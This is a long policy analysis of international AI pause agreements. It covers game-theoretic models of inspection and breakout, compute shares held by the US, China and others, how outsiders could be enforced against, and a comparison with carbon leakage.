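A long breakout time is of little use if a party would still gain by breaking the agreement. The invented example at the start fixed the probability of compliance at 0.8, regardless of how many inspectors the treaty had. An analyst can instead work out what each government gains by complying and by cheating, and predict that it will choose the option with the larger gain.

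A fixed probability of compliance can allow for coups, elections and misjudgement, but it doesn't show negotiators how to raise that probability. An incentive model shows which terms matter, but it predicts that a government will comply fully while compliance is in its interest and then stop. Gan has developed an incentive model for a pause between two countries.

### The payoffs

Each of the two countries in Gan's game either pauses AI development or secretly advances it. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the strategic future is worth another 4, which they split equally unless one advances alone. A catastrophe wipes out both values. Its probability is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

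| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 90% × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out while the rival pauses | 80% × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 60% × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 80% × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspections, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing than by pausing, whether its rival pauses (3.2 rather than 2.5) or advances (1.0 rather than 0.6). Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a mutual pause.

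Inspections change this by giving the other country a chance to respond. If inspectors discover a secret programme within the response window, the compliant country can restart its own, and both end up with the racing payoff of 1.0. A cheat therefore gains 0.7 if nobody notices in time (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if somebody does (1.0 instead of 2.5). Cheating stops paying when the chance of timely detection reaches

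0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5) = 32%

This is well short of certain detection because a cheat that fails loses about twice as much as a successful one gains.

With m findings a month and a window of w months, setting the chance of timely detection, 1 − e^(−mw), to at least 32% gives Gan's deterrence condition:

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

Here ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. If the window halves, inspectors need to detect violations twice as fast to deter the same cheat.

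### A deterred breach can still succeed

At exactly this level of monitoring, a government that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of getting away with it. A 32% chance of being caught is enough to make cheating not worthwhile for a government with these payoffs, but a leader who values control more highly, or who thinks the inspectors are incompetent, might still cheat.

A risk estimate therefore needs both the chance that a party attempts a breach and the chance that the attempt succeeds. If there is a 10% chance that a government cheats despite the incentives, and an attempt has roughly a 70% chance of success, the chance of a successful breakout is roughly 7%.

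Better monitoring could reduce the 68%, but in this example the parties wouldn't pay for it. Monitoring costs each country 27 times m. Before that cost, joining is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country accepts more than 1.5 / 27 = 0.056 findings a month. At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, that much monitoring gives a 49% chance of timely detection. To cut a cheat's chance of success to 10%, each country would have to spend 5.2, about twice what the mutual pause is worth to it.

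### When cooperation stops paying

The agreement is possible only while the monitoring needed for deterrence costs no more than the parties will pay. The two limits meet when the window is

0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

Gan calls this the critical window. The actual window is the follower's catch-up time, which shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 6.89 months by month 18.9. By month 24, deterrence would cost each country 1.8, and both would rather race.

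The date is sensitive to nearly everything. The table shows Gan's results for a planned 36-month pause.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Half-price monitoring and a two-month response | 25.4 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
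| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Leader would win 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |
| Follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace | 8.0 |
| Equal compute, with the follower six months behind | Never holds |

The figure of 31.8 is the end of the period the game covers, because after that the scheduled restart would come before a cheating party could catch up. Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, which makes cooperation more beneficial and cheating less tempting. Gan calculates that matched research would still lengthen the agreement if checking it raised monitoring costs by up to 27%.

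For the United States and China, month 8.0 may be a better guide than month 18.9, because China's estimated share of compute implies that its own research runs at about 30% of the leader's pace, compared with 13% in the baseline.

Rivals with equal compute have the hardest time keeping an agreement. The follower needs only 4.4 months to catch up, which is below the critical window from the first day. Halving the cost of monitoring lowers the critical window to 3.45 months, so an agreement could begin, and it would last about five months by Gan's formula.

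Compute grows more slowly during Plan A's five-year pause than in the example. According to a footnote in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the plan's compute grows by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. At 0.2, it doubles every 18 months instead of every six. The follower would then need about 57 months to build up the research capacity it has at month 18.9 in the example, so the clock might last for most of the five years.

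However, the plan makes the two countries more alike. By 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China 20%, and all algorithms are public. When two rivals have equal capability, whichever cheats is ahead from the first day, so Gan's result depends on how large a lead would be decisive. Cooperation never holds if a six-month lead is enough, but if it takes twelve months, cooperation holds until month 12.4, assuming compute doubles every six months.

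### How dangerous the parties think AI is

The risks in the game represent governments' beliefs about how dangerous AI is, and the results depend heavily on them. If one government thinks AI is half as dangerous as in the example, its three probabilities are 5%, 10% and 20%. By the same formulas, it is deterred only if its chance of being found out is at least 50%, and its critical window is nearly 18 months. The window is only 12 months at the start, so one such government is enough to rule out the agreement.

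A very high risk of catastrophe causes a different problem, because the threat to restart development may not be credible. In Gan's takeoff model, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, which gives racing a payoff of −0.2. Waiting while the rival advances has a higher payoff, unless the rival's advance makes catastrophe certain. A leader that caught its rival cheating would therefore prefer to stay paused, so monitoring would not deter cheating.

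Safety research gradually makes a race survivable, so the threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months. Under these risks, Gan finds that cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In the lower-risk version of the model, where a race carries a 28% risk, cooperation holds only through month 0.1, or through month 5.3 with half-price monitoring. The baseline date of month 18.9 therefore depends on governments seeing a race as dangerous enough to avoid, but not so dangerous that they can't credibly threaten one.

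### What the game leaves out

Gan chose the payoffs, and says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. The main result, that a shrinking window makes deterrence harder, would hold under different payoffs, but the date would change.

Several simplifications make the agreement easier to keep. Inspectors' findings are always true and public, so there are no false alarms and a government caught cheating cannot plausibly deny it. The other government responds to cheating at once and fully restores its position. But the game also leaves out renegotiation and repeated renewals, and two governments that expected to deal with each other for decades would have more to lose by cheating once.

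The payoff of 3.2 may also be too high. It is based on the assumption that overtaking a paused rival is decisive, but in Gan's own simulation the leader still finishes first after being overtaken. If only finishing first counts, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

The most serious limit is that mutual racing remains an equilibrium, in which neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose a government is sure that its rival is cheating. With a 32% chance of finding out in time, staying paused is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 0.6 = 0.73, while advancing is worth 1.0, so the government should advance even though it would prefer that both comply. Even when the conditions hold, the game shows only that two governments could keep the agreement if each expected the other to.

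### Could restraint pay without inspections?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Their preprint also models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, but has no inspectors. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to maximise safety. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is a loss of C for both states.

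A state whose rival is pausing should also pause if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (85%), and q is the rival's chance of winning if both choose the same policy. B measures how much racing improves a state's odds. It equals (1 − s) / σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

If two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty, so that W is 1, σ is 0.1 and q is one half, the threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.6. Both states race if catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, a world that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Above a second threshold, which is 8.9 by their formulas, is Safe Harmony, where each state pauses whatever the other does. Between the two thresholds is Trust, where a mutual pause and a mutual race are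 both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

The thresholds fall when there is less to win or more uncertainty about winning. They are 0.8 and 2.2 when σ is 0.2, and 0.8 and 5.9 when σ is 0.1 and W is 0.7. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, the threshold of 1.6 would rise to 2.9 because there would be less danger to avoid.

A large gap between the states can also prevent a mutual pause. If the frontrunner would win 88% of the time on equal terms, it pauses once C passes 1.4, even against a racing rival. The laggard keeps racing until C passes 3.6, because recklessness is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call the situation between these two thresholds Subversion. It also matters for estimates of leakage, because the leader's caution gives the laggard its opening.

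Gan treats inspections as essential because the model assumes that an undetected breakout always has a higher payoff than a mutual pause. Roussel and colleagues disagree because they allow catastrophe to be bad enough to reverse that order. The order would also reverse with Gan's numbers if the risk from one country advancing alone were above 34%, instead of 20%. A breakout would then yield less than the 2.5 from cooperating, and neither country would want to cheat even without inspectors.

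Whether a pause needs inspectors therefore depends on how dangerous each government thinks its *own* secret programme would be. A government might well fear its rival's AI but trust its own scientists, and it would then still be tempted to run a secret programme.

The preprint probably makes restraint look too attractive. In its model, a state that pauses can still win the contest, and winning this way carries no risk, so pausing resembles careful development more than a halt. The two states choose only once, consider catastrophe equally bad, and face no further danger once one of them wins. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and expect that adding more countries would make a pause harder to sustain.

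They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing open letters, mostly American polls, and the safety institutes that several governments founded in 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that the American or Chinese government would accept losing the race to avoid a catastrophe, which is what the thresholds measure. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

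In November 2026, when Gan's paper appeared, a pause between the United States and China was still only a proposal.

### Leaving in the open

Governments that no longer want an agreement can leave it openly instead of cheating. At month 24 of Gan's example, both would refuse to pay for the inspections, and the pause would end. At the start, the agreement with its inspections is worth 1.64 to each country, compared with 1.0 for a race, but by month 18 it is worth only 1.04. An election or a trade dispute that slightly lowered its value to either side would then be enough to end it.

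Some of Plan A's authors consider breakdown the larger danger. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that they estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is constant, it is about 6% a year, and a five-year pause has a 72% chance of surviving intact.

One author rounds the chance that the deal breaks down within ten years to 50%, and puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on track to, at around 20%. The same author thinks a breakdown would turn out slightly better than a successful covert project, by a factor of about 1.3. Breakdown would still account for nearly twice as much of the expected harm because it is more likely. If the two failures were independent, the deal would have only about a 40% chance of avoiding both for ten years.

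These figures are judgements, as the 75% risk of takeover was. Anyone proposing a plan has an obvious reason to want it to look workable, yet Plan A gives its own plan only about even odds of lasting a decade. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't stipulate the political change on which the policy depends. That is a fair criticism of the scenario as evidence about compliance, though the 48% figure at least quantifies the problem.

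Finke assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, and concludes that a great power would comply mainly to avoid damaging its reputation. That reason is stronger if the country still expects to gain from trade with the others. It might weaken if advanced AI made the country less dependent on them.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a fundamental change of circumstances can also justify withdrawal, but only if nobody foresaw the change and it radically alters what the treaty requires. Finke thinks a non-signatory with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories might count as such a change. Making withdrawal harder would not necessarily make a treaty last longer, because a government that cannot leave legally is more likely to violate the terms.

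A notice period gives the other parties time to prepare before one withdraws. The four months that Finke recommends is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that political scientists have compared. With a fixed end date, AI companies that expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last months preparing for rapid development, and everyone who wants it to end knows when to lobby.

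### Chips that a departing state could redirect

The idle compute that Tom Davidson compares to dry tinder would make a breakdown more likely as well as more dangerous. If any party could build superintelligence within days, each has reason to break the agreement before a rival does.

How much this objection matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without a deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to cause extinction, speeding it up can't make things much worse. If the risk was only 10%, because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the stockpile creates a danger that didn't exist before. The objection should therefore concern optimists about AI more than pessimists.

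Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction to keep the parties in the agreement. The United States would put nearly all of its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also need a regular encrypted signal from the other side to keep running. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose these chips and fall back on smaller reserves. The United States would then hold 80% of the remaining compute and China 8%, roughly the balance before the deal.

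Davidson doubts that this would work in a crisis. Inspectors would have to detect a violation and the other side would have to destroy the chips, all within days at most. If a third power such as Europe caught up, some of its data centres might be within reach of China but not the United States, which would then have to trust China to destroy them.

His greatest doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. Suppose the United States defects. China can either destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and race. Destroying them would do China great immediate harm and would cut its compute from about half of America's to a tenth. The leader's empty threat in Gan's high-risk case has the same problem, since a punishment deters only if the punisher would rather carry it out than not.

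The economic damage from enforcement makes the problem worse. To stop a defector from rebuilding, the other side would also have to destroy the defector's chip factories and much of its robot workforce, which by then would be most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, when far less was at stake.

One of Plan A's authors offers a partial reply. The United States could not defend data centres in Mongolia, so if the agreement broke down, China would be tempted to seize them, and American staff would destroy them on the way out. On this account, neither government has to choose to punish anyone, because each destroys its own chips to keep the other from getting them. This makes the threat more believable in a slow collapse that both sides can see coming, but it helps less against a defector that needs only a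 few days.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems attack data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world's economy. Governments that had paused because they did not trust advanced AI might also be reluctant to give it that power.

Davidson's preferred remedy is to begin with a cap on chips and let capabilities rise slowly through better algorithms. He thinks progress through compute is probably safer, but he prefers this approach because it is easier to reverse. If progress through algorithms proved too dangerous, governments could add chips later, whereas a world that had already built the chips would have to destroy them to reverse course. To limit leaks to covert projects, he would tighten security and favour methods that work only at large scale.

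A cap on chips would also change what each party gains by signing. Under Plan A, China nearly catches up with the United States in compute and has access to every published algorithm, so it would be in a far stronger position if the deal collapsed and neither side destroyed its chips. China therefore has a reason to join, while the United States has a reason to hesitate. Capping chips would preserve more of the American lead, which might make the United States more willing to sign and China less willing.

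## What if a leading AI country stays outside?

If the United States or China decides an agreement isn't worth signing, the other countries must either pause without that country or not pause at all. How much they could achieve by pausing depends first on the missing country's share of the world's AI compute.

Most of that compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there, about 10% in China (including Chinese-made chips) and 18% in the rest of the world. A chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, shows 75% for the United States, 15% for China, under 5% for the European Union and 5% for everyone else.

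Estimates of the American share are fairly consistent, but estimates of China's vary. Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large chip clusters put China's share at 15%, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips China has bought, smuggled, made and rented abroad, and gets about 2.8 million H100e. That is 16% of the world total of 17.1 million H100e in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, though the two counts may be from different months. A range of 10% to 16% for China seems reasonable.

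### Who signs, and what that leaves outside

The share of chips outside an agreement depends on who signs and on whether an analyst counts chips by where they are located, who owns them or who makes them.

| Signatories | Compute located outside | Compute owned by outsiders | Signatories' control of new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 28% | At most 29% | Most chip designers, but not the main factories |
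| Every country except China | 10% | Just over 5% | Nearly the whole supply chain |
| The United States and China | 18% | At most 24% | Most designers, but not the main factories |
| Every country except the United States | 72% | At least 71% | The main factories, but not most designers |

The locations come from Epoch AI's customs-based estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' ownership share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI puts the share owned by the five largest American cloud and internet companies at 71%. Including smaller American owners would raise the American share.

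An agreement between the United States and its allies would fall between the first two rows. On MUFG's figures, including the whole European Union would lower the 28% by less than five percentage points. Much of the remainder depends on countries such as Malaysia, which has no defence treaty with the United States but has attracted many data centres.

Location matters most for inspections, because a government can send inspectors to any data centre on its own territory. Ownership matters too, because a government can also give orders to its own companies about their data centres abroad. But AI companies often use chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them.

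Chinese developers also rent chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 about a fifth of China's compute was in rented data centres abroad. Rented chips made up a third of the compute China could use to train its most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100e. Epoch AI tracks foreign sites linked to Chinese tenants, and three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94% of the compute at those sites. If China refused to sign, Malaysia's signature would therefore matter far more than the size of its own AI industry suggests.

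Some Chinese companies also own chips located outside China, which they bought through subsidiaries in other countries. According to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026), they may have acquired hundreds of thousands of these chips before the US issued new guidance in May 2026.

Control of manufacturing determines how all these shares change. The makers of high-bandwidth memory matter as well as TSMC in Taiwan, because AI chips need that memory. According to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, South Korea's SK Hynix and America's Micron have close to 80% of that market. If China stayed outside an agreement that covered these suppliers, it would have to rely mainly on Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia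 in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 without foreign memory.

A US–China agreement without Taiwan has the opposite problem. It covers 82% of existing compute but not the factories that could supply others. Friedman criticises Plan A for treating Taiwan and other third parties as peripheral while assuming enforcement reaches the whole world.

The 18% of compute outside the United States and China probably isn't used to train the most dangerous models at present. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows that the two countries account for nearly all frontier training compute. But the owners of chips elsewhere could use them for such training. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 Europe will have about 5% of the world's compute and other countries outside the United States and China about 11%, so a US–China agreement would still leave about a sixth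 uncovered.

### When the leader pauses and the follower races

Gan's two-country model can represent a China that refuses to sign, because it includes runs in which the follower never slows down. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the global risk from 80% to 29% under the first-arrival rule, but only from 99% to 94% under the independent rule.

The 29% figure depends on the follower being harmless for most of the pause. The follower poses no danger until it reaches the Automated Coder, which takes almost exactly 12 months. The leader therefore has that year for safety research, and then restarts with all the compute it has accumulated.

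Under the independent rule, the leader's caution does little to reduce the risk from the follower's own programme. A global risk of 99% in a race and a risk of 75% from the leader's programme imply that the follower's programme alone carries a risk of between 94% and 98%. The world would still be in great danger even if the leader made its own AI perfectly safe.

The leader can also hold back in ways other than pausing. The table shows Gan's results for several policies, all with the follower racing. The two middle columns divide the global risk by whose AI causes the first catastrophe, and they don't always add up exactly because of rounding.

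| Leader's policy | Global risk, first-arrival rule | From the leader | From the follower | Global risk, independent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 67 | 13 | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19 | 10 | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 53 | 18 | 96% |
| Steady slowdown, 5% of compute to capability research | 41% | 11 | 31 | 86% |
| Steady slowdown, 0.85% to capability research | 67% | 4 | 64 | 67% |
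| More safety research at full speed | 57% | 41 | 16 | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49 | 47 | 99% |
| Research with older models | 87% | 51 | 36 | 97% |

Under the steady slowdowns and the full-speed safety policy, the leader uses 25% of its compute for safety research instead of the usual 5%. A monthly risk ceiling slows development just enough to hold the hazard at a set level. The last policy requires the leader to do its research with models from a fixed number of months earlier.

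### Why a risk ceiling can backfire

The risk ceiling makes the leader safer, and would lower its risk from 75% to 65% if there were no follower. But when a follower is racing, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80% to 97%.

The timing of the delay explains this. Hazard rises steeply with capability, so a ceiling restricts the leader most near the end of takeoff. The follower has no ceiling and learns about safety at half the leader's full-speed rate. While the leader waits at high capability, the follower nearly catches up and spends months in the most dangerous range of capability. At the closest point, the follower would need 1.5 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

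The same figures show how much more dangerous the follower becomes. The world survives if neither country causes a catastrophe, so dividing the global chance of survival by the leader's gives the follower's. In a race, that is 20% / 25% = 80%, which means that the follower has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe before the leader finishes. Under the ceiling it is 3% / 35%, or about 9%, so the follower's risk rises to about 91%. (The follower's column in the table shows a smaller number because it leaves out cases in which the leader has already caused a catastrophe.)

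This is a problem for proposals to cap risk in one country. The AI Futures Project's safety-case regime, for example, relies on American companies keeping their lead. That may not be enough, because under Gan's ceiling the leader keeps its lead throughout and global risk still rises. Gan tests only one setting of the ceiling, and a looser one might do less harm.

Steady slowdowns do better because they spread the delay over the whole takeoff, including the early part, when waiting is fairly safe. They can also be too severe. When the leader uses only 0.85% of its compute for capability research, takeoff lasts 47 months and the leader's contribution nearly disappears, but the follower's rises to 64 points. The two closure rules then produce the same result because both countries finish at about the same time.

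In Gan's model, domestic companies that coordinated their pace and had no foreign rival would choose to use 0.06% of their compute for capability research, and the risk would be 6%. If they did the same while a foreign rival raced, the rival would overtake them after about 13.6 months.

To be sure of never losing the lead, the leader has to move at least as fast as the follower's own research. With Gan's square root, the necessary research share is half the square of the follower's relative speed:

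0.5 × 0.131² = 0.86%

China's actual share of compute implies a much higher minimum. If China has 10% of the world's compute and the US has 72%, China's own research runs at 37% of the American pace, and the minimum share is about 7%. Even the 5% slowdown in the table would then give no guarantee, unless the leader finished before the follower caught up.

A government that cannot get its rival to sign might therefore prefer to spend more on safety without slowing down. Under the first-arrival rule, this keeps the country's whole lead and lowers risk by 23 points, compared with 51 for the 12-month pause. Under the independent rule, it lowers risk very little.

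### How long could the leader wait?

In Gan's baseline, a leader that pauses alone for 12 months has no lead left at the end. If it has overestimated its lead by a month, the follower passes it before the pause ends.

Recent estimates of the American lead are close to the six months that Gan assumes. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress puts it at about 6.5 months. The institute estimates that the United States has 16 times as much training compute as China, which would give a lead of about 13 months if Chinese companies did not learn from the outputs of American models. Gan assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, so a country with a sixteenth of the compute would move at a quarter of the pace. That is close to the 27% assumed for the follower's own research in the variant where the leader can wait only about nine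 months.

If a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best time for the leader to start its pause is month 14.8. The longest pause is still about 12 months, but the risk falls only from 87% to 49%.

A leading country could gain time by slowing its rival. The report behind Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead over China, partly to give the United States more time to manage the risks. Gan estimates how much several changes would add to the baseline pause.

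| Change in the follower | Longest pause by the leader | Global risk after that pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.4 months | 24% |
| Own research a quarter slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 15.2 months | 18% |

All of these figures use the first-arrival rule. Slowing diffusion adds the most time, but the table compares cuts of different sizes. Gan shows that, for small changes, slowing the follower's own research lengthens its catch-up time in proportion to the raw lead, while slowing diffusion lengthens it in proportion to the catch-up time minus the raw lead. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. With a four-month lead and the same catch-up time, the cut in diffusion would add about 0.8 months and the cut in research about 0.4. With an eight-month lead, those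 two figures would be swapped.

The United States took a step of this kind in November 2026. A new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk estimates that each tenth of rented compute that the rule blocks will delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay would require blocking about half. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, and warns that an exemption for systems that recommend content could become a large loophole.

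A six-month delay in compute would extend the pause by less than six months. If the rule stopped all rentals and China lost a fifth of its compute, its own research would slow by about 11%, assuming research speed scales with the square root of compute. That adds roughly 0.7 months to the catch-up time in Gan's simple formula. If China lost a third of its compute, as ChinaTalk's frontier figure implies, the increase would be about 1.2 months. Both estimates use the baseline in which most of the follower's progress comes from copying. Chip controls would have more effect on a rival that relied on its own research.

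### Persuading or stopping an outsider

The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks a unilateral halt would probably not be enough, and proposes a coalition large enough to restrain any country that stays outside. The coalition would first try to make membership attractive. Countries that join would get access to its computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, poorer members would get technical help, and the founders would pay for most of the early monitoring.

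Countries that refuse to join would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Members would ban imports of AI services developed there and could add sanctions and visa bans. They would also make it illegal for their own citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist forbidden research anywhere. Researchers who moved abroad to continue such work would risk arrest.

If an outsider still came close to building superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyber operations against the project, then to seizing or disabling its hardware. In extreme cases, the coalition could destroy models and facilities. The proposal applies these measures to every country, whether or not it has signed.

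Chip control is the most convincing of these tools against a small outsider. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest chip features, three companies dominate advanced memory, and existing chips wear out. MIRI's researchers say that if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Better algorithms could eventually overcome a shortage of chips, but the researchers expect this to take a poorly equipped state many years.

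The argument is much less convincing if China is the outsider. China already has a tenth or more of the world's compute and makes some of its own chips. An embargo would limit how fast that stock grows, but in Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.4 months to the leader's pause. If the United States were the outsider, the others could deny it new chips from Taiwan, but it would start with nearly three-quarters of the world's compute.

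Chip control also requires the country with the most influence over supply to use that influence. In December 2025, the United States decided to permit sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. IFP estimates that the resulting rule could allow sales of up to one million of these chips, which together would provide about four times the computing power of the chips China could produce itself in 2026. If China stayed outside a pause, the United States would have to reverse this policy before it could keep China short of compute.

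MIRI's researchers offer North Korea and Iran as precedents. North Korea faced severe sanctions after leaving the NPT, and other countries have repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. These cases show that governments will act forcefully to stop the spread of a dangerous technology. But North Korea still built nuclear weapons, and both countries are far easier to isolate than China or the United States.

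Sharing safety research is a more modest measure that doesn't require the outsider to stop. Under the independent rule, a 12-month pause by the leader alone leaves a 94% risk in Gan's baseline. The risk is 62% if the follower learns about safety at the leader's normal rate, and 47% if it keeps its own slower programme but also adopts half of the leader's progress. An outsider has good reason to accept this help, since its own AI endangers it too. The leader would have to choose carefully what to share, because some safety techniques also make models more useful.

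### The risks of enforcement

Attacking the data centres of a nuclear-armed state that stays outside the pause might start a major war, and threatening to attack could lead that state to hide its projects or put its forces on alert. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that partial membership would require "ever more invasive and destabilizing countermeasures".

Economic measures are less dangerous but still carry risks. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. An embargo would probably hurt China more, but it could lead to retaliation. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, so a complete embargo might give China another reason to move against the island. States that never accepted the coalition's rules may also see enforcement as a power grab, which would make undecided countries less likely to join.

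Estimates of a pause's value rarely include any of this. Gan's simulations count only AI catastrophes, and the paper does not model the cost or feasibility of slowing the follower. The risk reduction that advocates usually calculate would be the same even if enforcement led to a nuclear war that AI did not cause.

An analyst could include the risk of war by subtracting it:

net reduction = reduction in AI risk − (added probability of war × harm of the war relative to an AI catastrophe)

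As an invented example, suppose that threatening force lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by another 10 percentage points but adds a 10% chance of a major war, which would be half as bad as an AI catastrophe. The added risk of war then offsets 5 points, half of the gain, and a 20% chance of war would offset all of it. Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone would consider a war with many survivors much less than half as bad, and could support enforcement that others would consider reckless.

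The calculation should include only the added probability of war, because a race without any agreement could also end in war. MIRI's researchers expect the odds of war to rise if the most reckless countries race ahead while others hold back. Enforcement could lower the overall risk of war if it stopped that race, but nobody has published an estimate of either effect.

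## How far does the comparison with carbon leakage hold?

Leakage includes only the extra AI development that a pause causes in places it doesn't cover. Nobody seems to have published a leakage rate for AI, but economists have estimated one for climate policy many times, because restricting carbon emissions in some countries can similarly increase them in others.

### How carbon leaks

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines carbon leakage as the change in emissions outside a country or region that its climate policy causes. Suppose a carbon price cuts a country's emissions by 50 million tonnes a year, and emissions elsewhere rise by 10 million tonnes as a result. The leakage rate is 20%, and the world saves 40 million tonnes. In general,

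net reduction = reduction inside × (1 − leakage rate)

A policy with 90% leakage still reduces global emissions a little, and one with more than 100% increases them. The rate can also be negative. If a country cuts its emissions by 50 million tonnes, and other countries copy its cleaner technology and cut theirs by 5 million, the rate is −10% and global emissions fall by 55 million tonnes.

Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, review 64 studies of schemes in which a government caps emissions and lets companies trade permits. By 2025 there were 38 such schemes, covering about 23% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Leakage from them has several causes:

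- **Production moves.** Permits make steel from the regulated country more expensive, so customers buy it elsewhere, and eventually companies build their next plant elsewhere too.
- **Fuel gets cheaper.** The regulated country burns less coal and gas, which lowers world prices, so other countries burn more.
- **Technology spreads.** Companies develop cleaner methods to save on permits, and unregulated companies adopt them. This makes leakage lower or even negative.

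Changes in income also shift what people buy. If a scheme covers only large firms, production can move to smaller, dirtier ones in the same country.

### Modelled and observed rates

Most published leakage rates come from economic models that predict what a policy would do. Across the 25 modelling studies that Chen and colleagues could compare, the rate ranges from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. The rate falls by nearly 5 percentage points for every additional 10% of world emissions that a scheme covers. In one model, leakage from lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the European Union's efforts.

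Studies of what happened after schemes began find less leakage through trade. Chen and colleagues pooled three of these studies and found no statistically significant effect on international trade. Most of this evidence comes from the first three phases of the EU's emissions trading system. Companies also do not, on average, shift emissions to their own subsidiaries outside a scheme. Companies in China's pilot schemes did, but those in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama cut emissions at their unregulated sites as well.

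For investment, by contrast, four studies together show a clear shift away from regulated areas, including by French and German companies. Investment shifted even in the Chinese pilots, where the carbon price averaged only about $5 a tonne. Electricity also leaks, because a power company in a regulated American state can buy from a plant in an unregulated neighbouring state. In one model, leakage from California's scheme is 45%. Another study estimates 42% for electricity, but higher coal exports and gas production could push its total above 100%.

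Some newer work on trade finds a larger effect. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Production Leakage*, a set of slides for a January 2025 conference, that imports of carbon-intensive goods rise by 14.2% after a country introduces a carbon tax. This figure measures the change in imports, whereas a leakage rate compares the extra emissions abroad with the reduction at home.

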